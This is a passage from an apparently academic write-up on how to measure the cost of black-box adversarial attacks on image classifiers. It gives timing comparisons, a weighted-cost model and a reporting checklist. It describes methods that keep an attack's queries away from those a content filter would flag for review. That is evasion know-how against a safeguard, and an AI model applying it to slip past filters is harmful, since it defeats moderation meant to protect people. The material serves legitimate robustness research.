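| Latent-HSJA | 360 | 50.8 | 33.6 |
| Latent-HSJA | 720 | 95.1 | 64.0 |
| DiffAttack | 0 | 18.3 | 10.9 |
| ACA | 0 | 115.3 | 63.2 |

Doubling the query budget on the L40 added 1.9 seconds to Latent-ZOsignSGD, which estimates gradients from score changes, and 44.3 seconds to Latent-HSJA, which uses only labels. Latent-HSJA runs the remaining denoising steps for every candidate before it queries the target. The true gap per query is probably somewhat smaller, because Latent-ZOsignSGD ends each stage early once the image fools the classifier. Most of Latent-ZOsignSGD's 10.3 seconds seems to go into preparing the image and running the diffusion model, which it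 must do regardless of the budget. For an attack like this, the formula for total time needs a fixed term as well as one that grows with the number of queries.

The version with prompt search makes fewer queries than plain Latent-ZOsignSGD with a budget of 720, but takes nearly twice as long. It also adjusts the text prompt that guides the diffusion model, and each query used to do this requires another run of the model's noise predictor.

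Chen and colleagues also tested a version that changes the image only at the start and then runs all the denoising steps for each candidate. On the Blackwell GPU, it took 39.8 seconds, compared with 6.4 for the usual version with the same budget, and it left ResNet-50 with 34.5% accuracy instead of 21.8%. A comparison by queries alone would show that the usual version is the stronger attack, but not that it is also about six times faster.

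Runs were all shorter on the Blackwell GPU than on the L40, by about a third or more, but the ratios between methods' running times changed less. With 360 queries, Latent-HSJA took 4.9 times as long as Latent-ZOsignSGD on the L40 and 5.2 times as long on the Blackwell. Ratios therefore carry over from one machine to another better than times in seconds.

### When some queries cost more than others

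A plain count treats all queries alike. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, study label-only attacks in which the answer affects the price. In a content filter, for example, an image that the classifier still recognises as forbidden may lead to a review or a penalty, while one that it misclassifies doesn't. If a query that returns the original class costs $c^*$ and any other query costs 1, the total cost is

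$$N_{original}\, c^* + N_{other}.$$

Suppose two attacks make 1,000 queries each, and the classifier returns the original class for 500 of the first attack's queries and 100 of the second's. If each of those queries counts as $c^* = 10$ queries, the weighted totals are 5,500 for the first attack and 1,900 for the second.

Counting only the expensive queries can understate an attack's total cost. Earlier "stealthy" attacks treated cheap queries as free, and one of them made about a million for every 100 expensive ones. Even if an expensive query costs 1,000 times as much as a cheap one, that attack's cheap queries cost ten times as much in total as its expensive ones.

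Salmani and colleagues modify two parts of existing attacks. One is the binary search that many label-only attacks use to find the decision boundary between the original image and a misclassified one. Binary search tests the midpoint, so about half of its queries are expensive. The modified search tests a point nearer the misclassified image, dividing the interval in the ratio 1 to $c^*$. With $c^* = 9$ and a boundary that is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, only a tenth of the queries are expensive, and the average cost per query falls from 5 to 1.8. Each query rules out less of the interval on average, but halving the interval still costs about 3.8 instead of 5.

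They also change how an attack uses random samples to estimate a gradient at the boundary. They move the centre of the samples into the cheap region, so that fewer are expensive, and give more weight to the remaining expensive answers.

The benefit depends on the price ratio. With a ratio of 2 and a total cost of 10,000, the two changes reduced HopSkipJump's median L2 perturbation on one ImageNet classifier from 2.24 to 2.13. With a ratio of 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000, they reduced it from 23.7 to 12.3. Most of the gain came from the new gradient estimate, because attacks of this kind make most of their queries while estimating the gradient. For a tester who owns the classifier, every query costs the same, so a plain count is enough.

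### A short reporting standard

A paper that compares attacks should report:

- the success rate at several budgets, the number of images, and whether the rate covers only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack
- a curve of success against queries for all attacks, including failures, and an explanation of how failures enter any mean
- the number of images sent to the classifier, including those used to find a starting point, instead of generations or iterations
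- the success rate after rounding the final images to whole colour levels
- the total time per attack, divided into preparation, overhead and classifier time, with the CPU, GPU and batch size
- a curve of success against time, with all methods on the same hardware
- the price of each kind of answer, if prices differ, and the number of queries that received it
- the variation between repeated runs with different random starting points
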